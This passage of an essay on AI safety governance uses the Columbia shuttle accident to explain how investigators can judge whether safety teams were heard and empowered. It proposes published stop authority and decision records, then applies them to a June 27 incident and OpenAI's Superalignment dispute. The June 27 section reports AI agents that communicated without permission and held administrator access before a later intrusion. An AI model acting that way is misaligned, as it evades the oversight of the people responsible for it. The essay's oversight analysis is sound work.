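Warnings look clearer once people know what followed. Gehman dealt with this sensibly when he testified to Congress before the board had finished its work. According to Furniss, it was unknown whether pictures would have changed the outcome, but Gehman was still unhappy with how NASA had made its decision. An investigator can judge a decision separately from its outcome by listing what each person knew on the day and giving that list to an expert who doesn't know the result.

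It also helps to look at similar warnings that turned out to be false alarms. If on-call staff had investigated 40 port sweeps during hacking tests and found them all harmless, they would have had some reason to close the next one quickly. But a run of harmless cases can also mislead people. Shuttles had landed safely after earlier foam strikes, and managers came to see foam as a maintenance problem, even though the strike on Columbia was larger than any that analysts had seen before.

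Safety staff can use a lack of power as an excuse. A team that can only advise can still clearly write down the danger, the uncertainty and the action it wants, and send this to the person who decides. Rocha, for example, could have sent his email, but members of his team told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that they expected ridicule from colleagues and managers if they raised contrary views. To judge whether staff were free to speak, an investigator should find out what happened to the last person who objected.

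Managers have a matching duty to ask for concerns. The board admired the US Navy's nuclear reactor programme, where leaders encourage bad news and managers must critically examine an issue themselves if nobody offers a minority opinion. Shuttle managers said after the accident that worried engineers had been obliged to speak up. The board replied that leaders were at least as obliged to give engineers a workable way to do so.

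Some teams never ask for what they lack. If evaluators needed raw transcripts and didn't request them, managers can fairly claim they didn't know. But if managers had already turned down three such requests, those refusals better explain the evaluators' silence. A team may also not know what it could ask for, as with the military's cameras. A short written request, even one that seems hopeless, makes these situations much easier to tell apart later.

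A safety team can also lose an argument because it is wrong. An evaluator might want to hold back a model that answers questions about a dangerous virus, and a manager might show that the answers contain nothing that isn't in a standard textbook. Releasing the model would then override the evaluator, but it wouldn't be evidence that the team lacks power. A team that wins every argument might be raising only problems that everyone already accepts.

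Informal influence is the hardest thing for an outsider to judge. A respected researcher with no formal authority may be able to delay a launch with one conversation, while a colleague with the official power to stop it may know that doing so would end their career. At NASA, informal influence worked against the engineers. A tile expert whom managers trusted told them early on, without any analysis, that the foam was only a maintenance matter. Managers accepted this advice but insisted that requests for pictures go through official channels. An investigator can learn about such influence by asking staff on both sides whose opinion would have changed the decision.

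### What companies should record

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that AI companies publish who can stop a model and who answers for letting it continue. They require four things of an answer:

1. A named person with defined authority, who can later explain the decision.
2. The date on which the arrangement took effect or will take effect.
3. A number that someone else can measure, such as how many decisions staff challenged and how many changed as a result.
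4. A stop that people have used or have tested under independent observation, or an honest statement that neither has happened.

These would help most with the question of stop authority, and the number would provide part of the input for the calculation. But a company could meet all four requirements and still have a risk that no team covers, or two teams that never share their evidence. An investigator would need a record of each important decision to find such gaps.

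Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to write that record before they act on a decision. It would list who supplied the evidence, who objected and what they said, who made the decision, and whether anyone could still stop or undo it. Staff would add the outcome later. The record should cover earlier choices as well as releases, including which incidents the company classed as minor. That would have been useful for the events of June 27.

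If something went badly wrong, reviewers would judge the decision by whether people had disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty, answered warnings in writing and not retaliated against the critic. Judging people only by results can make them avoid difficult cases. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of a surgeon who keeps his patients' death rate low by refusing to treat very sick people.

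There are good objections to publishing this material. Anyone who knows who can stop a model also knows whom to pressure, and a detailed record may describe a weakness that the company hasn't fixed. People named as responsible for a decision may choose the option that is easiest to defend rather than the best one. Companies can also manipulate the numbers, for example by logging trivial objections and upholding them. The extra work would be harder for small companies than for large ones.

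Rosenbacke and colleagues accept most of these objections and suggest publishing only a summary of who made the decision, whether anyone challenged it and what happened. An independent supervisor would hold the evidence and the challengers' names, so that junior staff could object without facing retaliation. A board committee or an internal auditor could keep the full records until the company has such a supervisor. This would be less independent but much better than reconstructing events from memory.

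Naming the person who made a decision makes it easier to find out why they made it, but it would be unfair to treat them as the sole cause of a failure, because complex failures often can't be traced to one person. The loss of the space shuttle Columbia, for example, involved three requests for pictures, several managers and a flawed analysis.

### The June 27 decision

Much of the procedure can be applied to June 27, although OpenAI has published too little to complete it.

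The responders were clearly supposed to investigate security alerts, since a monitoring tool alerted them. It is less clear whether they were also supposed to deal with agents that communicated without permission. They had good evidence of that communication, but probably didn't know about the finding from May or the agents' administrator access. They recognised that the behaviour was unusual but misjudged its importance.

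The safety team had enough time, because the intrusion was still two weeks away. The team advised against a halt, so neither a lack of authority to order one nor an override can explain the decision not to halt.

Both the responders and management were probably at fault. The responders had reason to call in someone who understood the models' behaviour. Management had not made sure that the May finding reached them, and seems not to have given them clear rules on what to escalate. Management's share of the fault is probably larger, because the same division of knowledge also affected the July 5 response.

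The on-call log could change this assessment. If the responders had known about May, their mistake would look much worse. If a manager had told them earlier that they stopped too many tests, the mistake would look more like management's. Rosenbacke and colleagues also suggest that companies record how long it takes to understand a problem adequately after its first sign. This took about two months in the July incident, but they caution that one case can't establish what is normal.

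### Superalignment

The dispute between OpenAI's Superalignment team and the company's leaders was about resources over many months rather than one finding. The team had a clear mandate, and by the available accounts the leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power. That makes it a better example of a team that lacked what it needed than of one that never asked.

If those accounts are right, management was responsible for the shortage. But the accounts come from a leader who had resigned and from unnamed sources in news reports. OpenAI has not published the team's requests, the amounts it received or the reasons for any refusals. Managers may have had to choose between several safety projects, or may have thought particular experiments didn't justify the resources.

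Even with more computing power, the team might not have solved its very hard research problem. To judge the effect of the refusals, an investigator would need to know which experiments the team had to abandon and what it had expected to learn from them. There is also no public record of the team asking OpenAI to stop a model, so the case offers little evidence about whether the team could have stopped one.
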